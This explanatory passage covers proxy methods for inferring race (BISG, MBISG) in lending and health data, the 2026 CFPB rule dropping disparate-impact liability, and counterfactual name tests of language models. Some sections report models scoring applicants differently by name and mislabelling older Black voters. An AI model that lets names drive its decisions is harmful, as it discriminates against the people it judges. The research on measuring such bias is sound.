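The CFPB published its method in September 2014, in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*. It had tested BISG on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders record. BISG matched their reported race better than surname or address alone did, but it counted too few White applicants and too many minority applicants. The Bureau released its code and did not require lenders to use the same method.

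Two months later Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane of Charles River Associates, a consultancy, published *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market*. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, had paid for the work. Baines and Courchane analysed 8.2 million car loans and checked BISG against mortgage data.

Their most quoted finding was that BISG correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black applicants when they required a probability of at least 80%. The Bureau answered that it used the probabilities themselves and didn't turn them into labels. That is a good answer for estimating a gap, because an 80% threshold would leave out every Mary Johnson in Essex County, while a regression can still use her 74% probability.

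Baines and Courchane also found that summing the probabilities overstated the number of Black applicants by 41%. This objection is more serious because it concerns calibration. The Bureau had acknowledged the overcount among mortgage applicants and explained that they differ from the general population that the census tables describe.

The estimate of total harm can be correct even with the overcount. If BISG overstates everyone's probability of being Black by the same proportion, the regression spreads the true gap over too many people. The count of Black borrowers is 41% too high, but the estimated gap per borrower is 29% too small, so multiplying the two gives the correct total. Real errors are unlikely to be so uniform, and an overcount concentrated in places with unusually high or low markups could bias the total in either direction.

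The last main objection was about controls. Baines and Courchane argued that the differences in markup largely disappeared once they corrected for errors in the proxy and took account of market conditions, such as where the borrower lived and whether the car was new. The Bureau replied that the buy rate already reflected the borrower's credit risk, so a control for credit score would not explain a charge added to that rate. It was willing to consider other controls case by case. Its reply is convincing on credit scores but less so for a dealer who cut the markup to match a rival's offer, since a loan file may not record the offer.

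Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee took up the criticism in three reports between November 2015 and January 2017, all titled *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy*. Using internal documents, they argued that CFPB officials knew about the weaknesses of BISG. They also accused the Bureau of exploiting Ally's need for regulatory approval of a change in its legal status, and of designing a payment process that would send money to White borrowers. The Bureau defended proxies by saying that the law generally stopped car lenders from recording race, leaving nothing better to use. This justifies using proxies to estimate the gap, but does not answer the complaint that White borrowers would be paid.

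### Congress repeals the bulletin

In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the 2013 bulletin was legally a rule. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent rules by a simple majority, and because the CFPB had never submitted the bulletin for review, Congress could still cancel it. The Senate voted 51 to 47 for repeal and the House 234 to 175. President Trump signed the resolution on May 21, 2018.

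The repeal prevents the Bureau from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. It did not mention BISG, and it left ECOA and Regulation B unchanged, including the effects test. Car lenders could therefore still be liable for a discriminatory markup policy, though the Bureau's bulletin on that liability was no longer in effect.

### What the 2026 rule changed

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't amend a statute, but it can direct agencies to revise their regulations and enforcement. The CFPB proposed its revision in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In April 2026 it adopted the proposal without substantive changes, and the rule took effect on July 21.

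*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, compares the old and new wording of the commentary on Regulation B. Under the old commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably have met as well by less harmful means. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it works as a proxy and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

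The word "advantaging" extends the ban to proxies meant to help a group. A lender that uses rent payments in its credit scores because they predict repayment has a neutral reason, but one that adds them to approve more Black applicants may be using a proxy with the intention of advantaging a group.

The Bureau bases its case for the change mainly on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It relied heavily on a phrase in that act about making a home unavailable, which refers to the result of an action and not to anyone's state of mind. ECOA simply forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other protected attributes, and the Bureau concluded that this phrase does not refer to effects.

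Opponents replied that the section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans has no such language about results either, yet the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau answered that the same section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that ECOA has no equivalent. Opponents also pointed out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that this could just as well refer to degrees of intent.

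The opponents' best evidence is probably the legislative history from 1976, when Congress added race to the act. A Senate report from that year states that courts and agencies are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Federal Reserve, which wrote the credit rules at the time, based the effects test on this history. The Bureau did not dispute what the report says but gave it less weight than the statute.

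Courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed it without deciding. A Fifth Circuit case offered another opportunity to decide the question in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the court to rule that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Chamber's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) reports only that the lower court had acted within its discretion in ruling for the defendants. The Chamber would probably have said so if the court had accepted its argument about ECOA.

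In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies' readings. Borrowers can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but as NCLC explains, they would have to persuade a court to reject the Bureau's interpretation.

### Whether lenders may still use proxies

Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using proxy analysis to estimate the make-up of their applicants and check their own compliance with ECOA. The Bureau declined to add this to the rule. It considered the necessary guidance too detailed for a regulation, and said it had neither the authority nor the expertise to explain how to comply with other laws on disparate impact.

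The rule neither permits nor bans proxy analysis, although some law-firm summaries have read it as permission. Regulation B still lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate. Estimating the racial make-up of last year's borrowers does not by itself change how the lender treats anyone.

Proxy analysis also remains useful for finding disparate treatment, which is still illegal. Industry commenters asked the Bureau to state that a statistical gap alone can't prove disparate treatment, but it refused that request too and left the question to the courts.

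The explanation published with the rule is less encouraging to lenders. In it, the Bureau says the effects test compelled lenders to do fair-lending analysis, and treats this compulsion as part of the constitutional problem with the test. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the analysis is lawful but that the present Bureau disfavors it.

Testing also creates a record that a borrower's lawyer might obtain. Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to protect some test results from disclosure, so that lenders would be encouraged to test themselves. The protection covers tests that produce new information, such as sending people to pose as customers, but not a BISG test, which is a statistical analysis of existing loan files. A bank may still be able to keep a BISG test confidential if its lawyers commissioned it.

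### The racial-balancing argument

Some argue that measuring disparities leads to racial balancing. A disparate-impact claim requires a gap in outcomes, so a lender that wants to avoid such claims has to look for gaps, which means sorting its applicants by race. If it finds a gap, adjusting decisions to shrink it may be cheaper than defending its policy in court. But adjusting decisions because of race is itself disparate treatment. The CFPB cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2009 that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales".

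The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, not private lenders, so critics of disparate impact argue that the government is causing the discrimination. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, applies the same reasoning to organisations that receive its grants. It argues that these organisations may not know about an unintended disparity until they investigate, and that the threat of liability then coerces them to consider race.

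Opponents of the rule replied that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing by race. They also argued that a lender, unlike a university with a fixed number of places, can approve one applicant without refusing another. That is only partly right, because a lender with limited funds has to choose between applicants. A better reply is that the old test allowed unequal outcomes if the lender had a good enough reason for them.

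How a lender closes the gap matters legally. It could charge individual customers less because BISG gives them a high probability of being Black, which would plainly be disparate treatment. Or it could drop a minimum loan size for everyone because the minimum excludes many Black applicants and earns the lender almost nothing. No decision about an applicant would then depend on race, but race would still have influenced the choice of policy, which critics of disparate impact also object to.

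The hardest cases involve credit models. A lender can train hundreds of versions that predict default about equally well, then choose the one with the smallest racial gap. The chosen model doesn't use anyone's race or BISG probability as an input. It is unclear whether this selection is a search for a fairer policy or racial balancing, and the ban on "advantaging" makes the practice riskier than it was before July.

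Errors in the proxies make actually balancing prices an even worse idea. A lender that adjusted its prices until the estimated gap was zero could leave half the real gap in place or create one in the opposite direction. This is a good reason to keep the probabilities out of individual decisions, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the gap.

### When a language model reads the name

Suppose a lender gives a language model each loan application, including the applicant's name, and asks for a risk score. If the lender tells the model to mark down applicants who seem to be immigrants from a particular country, the lender commits disparate treatment, even though the model has to guess their origin.

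Suppose the prompt does not mention ethnicity, but the model scores José Garcia lower than John Miller when their applications are otherwise identical. Nobody at the lender intended this. The lender could argue that the risk score is a neutral criterion and that no one designed or applied it to disadvantage Hispanic people, which would be a defence under the Bureau's new wording.

Garcia could reply that the wording about neutral criteria does not apply. The two applications differed only in what the names suggested, so the lender treated him differently because of his apparent ethnicity. Another part of Regulation B's official commentary, on the general ban on discrimination, would support him. It states that disparate treatment is illegal whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate, and the 2026 changes did not alter that passage. The Supreme Court has also held, in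 a 1977 employment case, that disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive but that courts can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment alone.

Garcia's argument seems stronger where changing only the name changes the result. Comparing matched applicants is a long-established way to prove disparate treatment by human staff, and it would be odd if lenders could escape liability by having a model read the applications. But judges who give weight to the Bureau's emphasis on intent could decide otherwise, because a model has no legal intent and the lender may not have known that the name affected the result.

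A lender's legal position gets worse once it knows that names change its model's scores. In equal protection cases, the Supreme Court distinguishes acting because of a harmful effect from acting in spite of it, so knowledge alone may not amount to intent. But a name has no legitimate role in predicting whether someone will repay a loan, and a lender can usually remove it before the application goes to the model. If the lender knowingly leaves names in, a court could reasonably ask what purpose they served other than discrimination.

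Other details can still suggest ethnicity after the name is removed. An email address often contains a surname, and a bank statement may show payments to a church or transfers to relatives abroad. If the model scores people lower because of such details, which might also be related to credit risk, the case looks more like disparate impact, for which the Bureau no longer recognises liability under ECOA.

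Lenders can test whether names directly affect decisions by submitting the same applications under different names, as researchers have done in experiments with models as loan officers. This test doesn't require estimating any real applicant's race, but it does require many names for each group, because the names in a single pair might also suggest different ages or social classes. Lenders also need a BISG regression to detect gaps caused by everything else in the application.

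Many commenters warned the CFPB that discriminatory intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The Bureau replied that borrowers could still challenge neutral policies that were proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability might discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. It added that any remaining gap in protection was Congress's choice. In these replies, the Bureau did not explain what a borrower should do when a model discriminates without anyone intending it.

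### What still requires or rewards testing

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages and other loans secured by homes. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the standard to the courts. In August, it proposed extending the change to its rules for grant recipients. NLIHC, a housing advocacy group, noted that the August proposal made no further changes to the Fair Housing Act regulation. Even if HUD deletes that regulation, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under the Act will stand.

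Mortgage lenders rarely depend on surnames because they normally have their applicants' self-reported race. (When an applicant who applies in person declines to answer, the lender notes race from appearance or surname.) Lenders that offer car loans and credit cards depend on proxies much more, but the Bureau has dropped the effects test for them, so they now have less reason under federal law to use name-based inference than mortgage lenders do.

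State law fills part of the gap. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, and Maryland codified protections against discriminatory effects in housing in May 2026. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September confirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending.

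New Jersey has gone further than most states. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule covering home lending, housing, employment, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association objects that a challenger can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. The challenger also doesn't have to show that the gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve its aim.

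The association argues that this makes race-conscious decisions the safest course for lenders, and that federal law forbids such decisions. It wants the court to strike down the rule, arguing that it violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it. No judge had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported in September.

If the association's description is accurate, the rule gives lenders a strong reason to measure their own outcomes, because a lender accused on the basis of census figures would want better figures to defend itself with. The association says that every member lending in New Jersey must now check whether its underwriting and prices produce uneven results, although it presents this as an unfair cost.

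For small-business loans, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to ask a firm's principal owners directly for their race, sex and ethnicity, though owners may refuse to answer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2021 proposal would have required lenders to guess the race of some owners who refused, based on their appearance or surname, but the 2023 rule dropped this requirement. The Bureau has since moved to reduce the number of lenders and loans covered, but the requirement to ask about owners' race comes from the statute.

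### The suits against the federal rule

Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the Bureau's 2026 rule. The first group sued in Washington on May 27. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists another non-profit, Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, as co-plaintiffs. The companies advise lenders on fair lending. Their work includes finding and reducing bias in AI credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The companies could lose business if the rule makes lenders less worried about disparate impact.

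The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, exceeds the Bureau's authority and is arbitrary. They also object to the procedure, including a 32-day comment period that ran over a holiday. The CFPB had already defended the comment period when it issued the rule, citing the number and detail of the comments it received. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a separate claim that the rule is invalid because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed. The plaintiffs could therefore win without the court deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

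The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides have agreed to seek judgment without a trial, and that Judge Beryl Howell has scheduled written arguments into January 2027.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The suit challenges the end of the effects test, the new restrictions on special-purpose credit programmes and the weaker ban on discouraging people from applying for loans, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, represent the plaintiffs.

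A victory in either case might not help people who borrow in the meantime. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A car lender that stopped monitoring its dealers' markups in July 2026 could rely on that protection against a federal disparate-impact claim, but not against a claim under state law.

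## Imputed race and ethnicity in health equity work

Health organisations infer race from names because many of their records have no entry for it, or a wrong one. This is a form of imputation, which means filling in missing data with estimated values or probabilities. Hospitals and health insurers may also ask patients their race directly, whereas car lenders usually may not ask borrowers.

Without data on race and ethnicity, a health plan can't tell whether its Black members get cancer screening as often as its White members. The *Race and Ethnicity Stratification Resource Guide* (2026) from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits American health plans, cites a 2016 federal analysis of public insurance for low-income people, in which only 21 states had race and ethnicity data for more than 90% of enrollees. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending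 for Maternity Care* used data from a large Massachusetts insurer, which had self-reported race for 19% of the members studied and imputed it for the other 81%.

Existing race and ethnicity records may be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared the records of three children's health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents. Even on the most lenient comparison, the recorded race was wrong for about one in five children in one system and up to one in nine in the other two.

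An algorithm that adjusts Social Security records produces one of the race codes used in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. *A Resource Guide*, from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compares this code with nursing home assessments, in which people state their own ethnicity. Of the people the code listed as Hispanic, 28% did not identify as Hispanic. The rate may differ among people who have never been in a nursing home.

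### How Medicare's method works

RAND researchers adapted BISG into Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. The current version, 2.1.2, dates from 2023, and Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026) explains it to researchers.

The method starts with ordinary BISG probabilities for six groups: American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian American, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander; Black; Hispanic; multiracial; and White. It then adds the person's race code, first name, demographic details and type of coverage from Medicare's files.

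The race code is probably the most useful addition. Mary Johnson of Essex County had a 74% probability of being Black based on her surname and address. The combined probability should be much higher if her Medicare record lists her as Black, and much lower if it lists her as White. But the code isn't conclusive. A record that lists someone called Garcia as White, for example, is only weak evidence that she isn't Hispanic.

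To decide how much weight to give each piece of information, the researchers needed people whose race they knew. Medicare regularly surveys its members about their care and asks for their race and ethnicity. For version 2.0, the researchers used data from 284,627 people who answered the 2014 survey to fit a model that predicts self-reported race and ethnicity from administrative records. They compared several candidate models by cross-validation, fitting each to part of the sample and checking its predictions on the rest.

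CMS then applies the model to everyone enrolled on March 1 of a given year, including people who never took the survey. The file gives each person a probability for each of the six groups and has a column for the most probable group. Multiracial is the most probable group for very few people, and CMS assigns them to their second most probable group instead, so the column lists no one as multiracial.

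### Accuracy by group

The guide reports accuracy as a C-statistic. For Black members, this is the chance that a randomly chosen Black member gets a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen member of another group. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.0. MBISG scores 0.99 for Black members and for the combined Asian and Pacific Islander group, and 0.97 for Hispanic and White members.

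The imputation method scores only 0.84 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. CMS advises caution with this group and, ideally, an effective sample of at least 300 people. CMS does not recommend drawing any conclusions from the multiracial probabilities.

Names and addresses alone do much worse for both groups. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* covered 24.4 million people who enrolled through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, between 2015 and 2021. It used first names, surnames and addresses, without a race code like Medicare's. The C-statistic was 0.62 for American Indians and Alaska Natives and 0.67 for multiracial people. The race code probably explains much of Medicare's better result for Native people, although the two populations also differ.

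Such codes are themselves unreliable for Native people. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico, in which existing datasets misclassified more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

Multiracial people's self-reports, which are used to check the method, may also change over time. *Consistency in Self-Reported Race-and-Ethnicity Over Time* examined whether such changes could explain MBISG's weaker results. If someone ticks two races one year and one the next, no method can match both answers.

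For the larger groups, MBISG produces probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than ordinary BISG does. It gives nine in ten Medicare members a probability above 0.90 of belonging to one group, so estimates of disparities should be more accurate. In the earlier example of a lender with a true gap of ten points, weighting by probabilities of 75% and 15% gave a gap of 3.6 points. With probabilities of 95% and 5%, the same calculation gives 8.1 points.

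The guide also describes multiple imputation. The analyst makes several copies of the data and, in each copy, assigns every person to one group at random according to their probabilities. Someone with a 0.9 probability of being Hispanic is assigned to the Hispanic group in about nine copies out of ten. The analyst then compares the groups in each copy, averages the results and widens the margin of error according to how much the results vary, which accounts for uncertainty about each person's race. But the random assignment doesn't use the outcome, so on average it shrinks the estimated gap between groups about as much as weighting does.

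### Tests on patient records

Hospitals usually lack both Medicare's race code and its surveys. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues studied the electronic records of more than 7.7 million patients and found that a machine-learning model using names and locations did better than BISG, mainly because it identified minority patients better. Adding other information from the health records made little difference, so a hospital has little reason to search patients' diagnoses for clues to their race.

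Commercial databases of insurance claims also impute race, and their errors can be large. *Real-World Observational Analysis of Clinical Characteristics and Treatment Patterns*, a study of people with chronic drooling, cites an evaluation of imputation methods similar to the one used in its database. Those methods identified only 48% of Black participants and wrongly labelled 3% of the others as Black. Of the people labelled Black, 71% were Black, and that share would be lower in a health plan with few Black members.

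Race and ethnicity can be imputed without names. In 2026, *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* compared four methods that use individual and neighbourhood characteristics, using the records of 5,309 children treated for staph infections at two Atlanta hospitals. On 554 children set aside for testing, the best method identified race correctly for 83.9% and the worst for 73.6%. The methods did worst for Hispanic children and for those whose race was "Other".

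### When missing records hide a disparity

The case for imputation is strongest when race is missing more often for some groups than for others. Suppose a disease affects 300 in every 100,000 Black residents of a city and 200 in every 100,000 White residents. Race is missing from 40% of the Black patients' records and 10% of the White patients' records. A health department that drops incomplete records will count 180 cases per 100,000 in both groups and find no disparity.

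Race data are often missing more for some groups than for others. On HealthCare.gov, the people who didn't report their race were disproportionately Black or Hispanic. In one urban county, researchers studying covid imputed missing race and corrected for misclassification. This made the absolute gap in reported case rates between Black and White residents 1.3 times as large as in the complete records, and the gap between Hispanic and White residents 1.6 times as large.

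*Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, published in 2025, used birth records in which 45% of race and ethnicity data were missing. The researchers filled the gaps with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names. In their earlier work, BIFSG had given less biased estimates of preterm birth than either dropping incomplete records or ordinary multiple imputation. They left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial patients because there were too few of them, so these groups were missing from the analysis despite the imputation.

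The choice of race data can also change which disparities researchers find. HealthITAnalytics' *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Race and Ethnicity Data Inaccurate* reports on a study in which the estimated prevalence of dementia among Hispanic people depended on the source of the race data. The self-reported data showed a particularly high prevalence, which a researcher using a different race variable could have missed.

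Researchers can validate imputed values only for people who reported their race. Those who leave the question blank may differ from people with similar names and addresses who answer it. A health plan could test this by following up with a sample of members who didn't answer.

### What broad groups hide

Suppose half of a health plan's Asian members have Indian ancestry and the other half have Vietnamese ancestry. If 80% of the members with Indian ancestry and 60% of those with Vietnamese ancestry are up to date with cancer screening, the rate for Asian members is 70%. If the rate for White members is also 70%, the plan will see no problem. MBISG can't reveal this gap either, because it has only one category for all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

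In Scotland, according to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, poor ethnicity data in health records hid a 68% higher covid risk among White Gypsy/Travellers. The data also led researchers to underestimate the risk for Bangladeshi and Arab people.

*IDEAL*, a project in New York, is testing BISG and surname lists on hospital and immunisation records to find groups that health data represent poorly. Its researchers don't consider either method an appropriate replacement for self-report. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* tested patients' preferred language as another clue at three New York emergency departments. A preference for Korean or Vietnamese narrows down a patient's background far more than the category "Asian" does, but language doesn't help with patients who prefer English.

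Language models could help with finer groups, since they can list typical Korean or Bangladeshi surnames, as Chasalow and colleagues had one do for several Asian origins. But researchers have mostly tested language models on voters' names, and one result should concern anyone who plans to use them on patients. When Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to label North Carolina voters, it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly as a result, the estimated age gap between White and Black voters was 6.0 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years.

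Because age affects the risk of most diseases, a model that left out older Black patients in the same way could make Black patients look healthier than they are. Pipal and colleagues found that filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error from selection but not from wrong labels.

### Charts and outreach

The MBISG guide calls the method "unsuitable for making statements about the race and ethnicity of individual Medicare beneficiaries". NCQA likewise says that plans may use imputed values to estimate disparities across their membership, but not to assume anything about a particular member or guide that member's care. But NCQA doesn't require auditors to check that plans follow this guidance or that their imputation methods are accurate.

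One reason to keep imputed values out of patients' charts is that clinicians and researchers may later mistake them for the patient's own answer. NCQA's rules already allow a similar confusion by classifying Medicare's enrolment data as "direct", meaning self-reported, although NCQA acknowledges that CMS supplements those data with imputation. NCQA is now reconsidering that classification. If an organisation does store imputed values, it should label them as such and replace them when the patient gives an answer.

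Outreach is less clear-cut. The MBISG file includes a prediction for individual use, which sorts people into four categories by how likely they are to prefer survey material in Spanish. CMS calculates the prediction from each person's probability of being Hispanic and the share of county residents who speak Spanish and have limited English. It developed the model from a randomised experiment on survey methods.

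This use seems easy to defend. A bilingual letter sent by mistake does little harm, because a recipient who reads only English can ignore the Spanish. It would be harder to defend sending screening reminders only to members whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. At the 48% recall from the claims database, the plan would miss more than half of its Black members. A plan usually knows who is overdue for screening, so it can write to all of them. It could still use imputed data to decide which neighbourhoods need a mobile clinic, since that doesn't require knowing any individual's race.

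### Whether imputation excuses a failure to ask

If a plan can fill every gap with an estimate, it has less reason to train staff to ask about race and ethnicity or to persuade members that answering is safe. NCQA prefers self-reported data but sets no minimum, so a plan could impute everyone's race and still meet NCQA's reporting rules. NCQA has said it may eventually require plans to get a certain percentage of their data directly from members.

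The argument for imputing race and ethnicity now is that collecting self-reported data takes years, and patients need better care in the meantime. According to *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care*, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts greatly improved its self-reported data while using imputed data to send physician groups annual comparisons of care by race. Many of the groups found these comparisons helpful.

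The insurer's plans to pay physician groups for more equal care made errors in the data more important. One group compared the insurer's imputed data with its own self-reported data. In preliminary figures, the two datasets disagreed for 20% to 30% of Hispanic patients and 49% of Black patients. The group expected to have to track its performance separately with each dataset. Payments based on imputed data could reward or penalise a group for the insurer's mistakes, so there is a strong case for collecting self-reports before tying payments to the results.

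### The rules in late 2026

For 2027, NCQA expects health plans to report 24 quality measures by race and ethnicity, including cancer screening, blood pressure control and prenatal care. In a separate measure describing their membership, plans must also report how much of their race and ethnicity data is self-reported, imputed or unknown. NCQA counts a member's declining to answer as a self-reported response and a question left blank as unknown.

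On April 9, 2025, by contrast, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approved removing the voluntary race and ethnicity questions from the model enrolment form for private Medicare plans, according to *Non-substantive Change Request* (Nguyen, 2025). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had adopted detailed categories for these forms only in 2022. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, objected that CMS gave no explanation and skipped the public comment period that the law requires.

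In its *January 2026 Enrollment Form Changes FAQ*, CMS told plans to use the new form from January 1, 2026. Applicants could use older forms before then, but plans had to report these applicants' race and ethnicity to CMS as "form left blank" or "I choose not to answer", even if the applicants had answered. Some federal records may therefore wrongly show that applicants declined to answer. If a plan later relied on those records, it could count the false refusals as self-reported responses under NCQA's rules.

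In April 2026, CMS also withdrew several health equity requirements. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) no longer requires private plans to include work on reducing disparities in their quality programmes, or to publish annual equity analyses of how they decide which care to approve. CMS also dropped a planned reward for good results among disadvantaged members, which was based on low income and disability, not race. Approved researchers can still use MBISG after these changes.

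Federal agencies are slow to adopt the current standards for race data. OMB revised the standards in 2024 to combine race and ethnicity into one question, add a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and require more detailed answers, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) explains. OMB (2025) said the revisions remained in effect but postponed some deadlines. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029 to comply, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. OMB (2026) moved the deadline for their action plans to March 28, 2027.

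The standards may not last until then. In December 2025, an official confirmed that the administration was considering whether to keep the revisions, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. In May 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use them in its large annual American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

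NCQA already includes the Middle Eastern or North African category, but the census surname table does not, so standard BISG can't assign anyone to it. Language models might be able to. Pipal and colleagues treated some voters as unlabelled because a model had classified them as "Middle Eastern", which was not one of the four categories they scored.

*Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) reported in September on a plan to stop asking about race in the census. The plan was still only a proposal in November, when *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) covered the debate.

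Public health agencies need the census to turn counts into rates. About 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans died of heart disease in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans, which can't be calculated without the size of each population. Imputation could not replace the census question on race and ethnicity, because BISG and MBISG get their surname and neighbourhood figures from people's answers to it. If the 2030 census drops the question, both methods will have to rely on increasingly outdated tables or smaller surveys.

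## What happens when a model responds to a name without being asked

A health plan that imputes its members' race chooses a method and can compare the resulting labels with what members report. When a language model infers ethnicity or nationality from a name without being asked, it produces no labels to compare, so researchers change the name and check whether the answer changes too.

### The counterfactual name test

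In a counterfactual name test, a researcher submits the same prompt many times, changing only the name. The prompt might be a job application followed by a request for a decision. If typically Black names get different decisions from typically White names, and the difference is too large to be chance, the names caused it. Economists had long used the same design to test human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers called back fictitious applicants with names like Emily and Greg about 50% more often than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

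The test needs many repetitions, partly because chat models usually choose their words with some randomness. The same prompt with the same name can produce two different answers, so a researcher has to know how much the answers vary when the name stays the same. Detecting small gaps also requires large samples. If a model accepts about half of all applicants, a comparison of 500 separate applications per group has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is too wide to reliably detect a two-point gap. With 10,000 per group, the margin is about 1.4 points. Submitting the same applications for both groups narrows it further, because differences in qualifications cancel out.

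A gap shows that the names mattered, but not which of their associations did. Lakisha may suggest a social class and a generation as well as a race, and a Thai name in an English prompt may suggest a foreigner. The way researchers choose names can add other associations. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo took many of their names from the rosters of academic and music competitions, and acknowledge that national delegates often come from better-off families. The applicant loses the job whichever association was responsible, but a developer who removes a model's representation of race won't close the gap if the model was reacting to class.

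A model's decisions can also depend on names even when there is no gap between groups. Suppose that changing White names to Black ones turns 10% of decisions from yes to no and a different 10% from no to yes. The two groups would have the same acceptance rate, but one applicant in five would get a decision that depends on the name.

### The names of ChatGPT's users

Most name tests concern people whom someone else is judging, such as job applicants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, examines how ChatGPT treats its users. The researchers took real user requests and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 tasks in nine domains, with names typical of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

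To avoid reading millions of private conversations themselves, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o read them and report only general patterns. GPT-4o compared the answers given under different names and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. In OpenAI's published example, it compares answers written for users named John and Amanda without being told which user received which answer.

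The overall rate of about 0.1% counts all cases, including the many in which the name made no important difference. Of the differences that names caused, fewer than 1% reflected a harmful stereotype. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks with long answers, and highest for "Write a story". GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the published comparison, had the highest rates, up to about 1% in some domains. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

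Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for better answers after it has learned to predict text. Eloundou and colleagues found that this stage significantly reduced harmful stereotypes. Developers can therefore change the rate of harmful stereotypes, and a model's rate before this stage is a poor guide to its rate afterwards.

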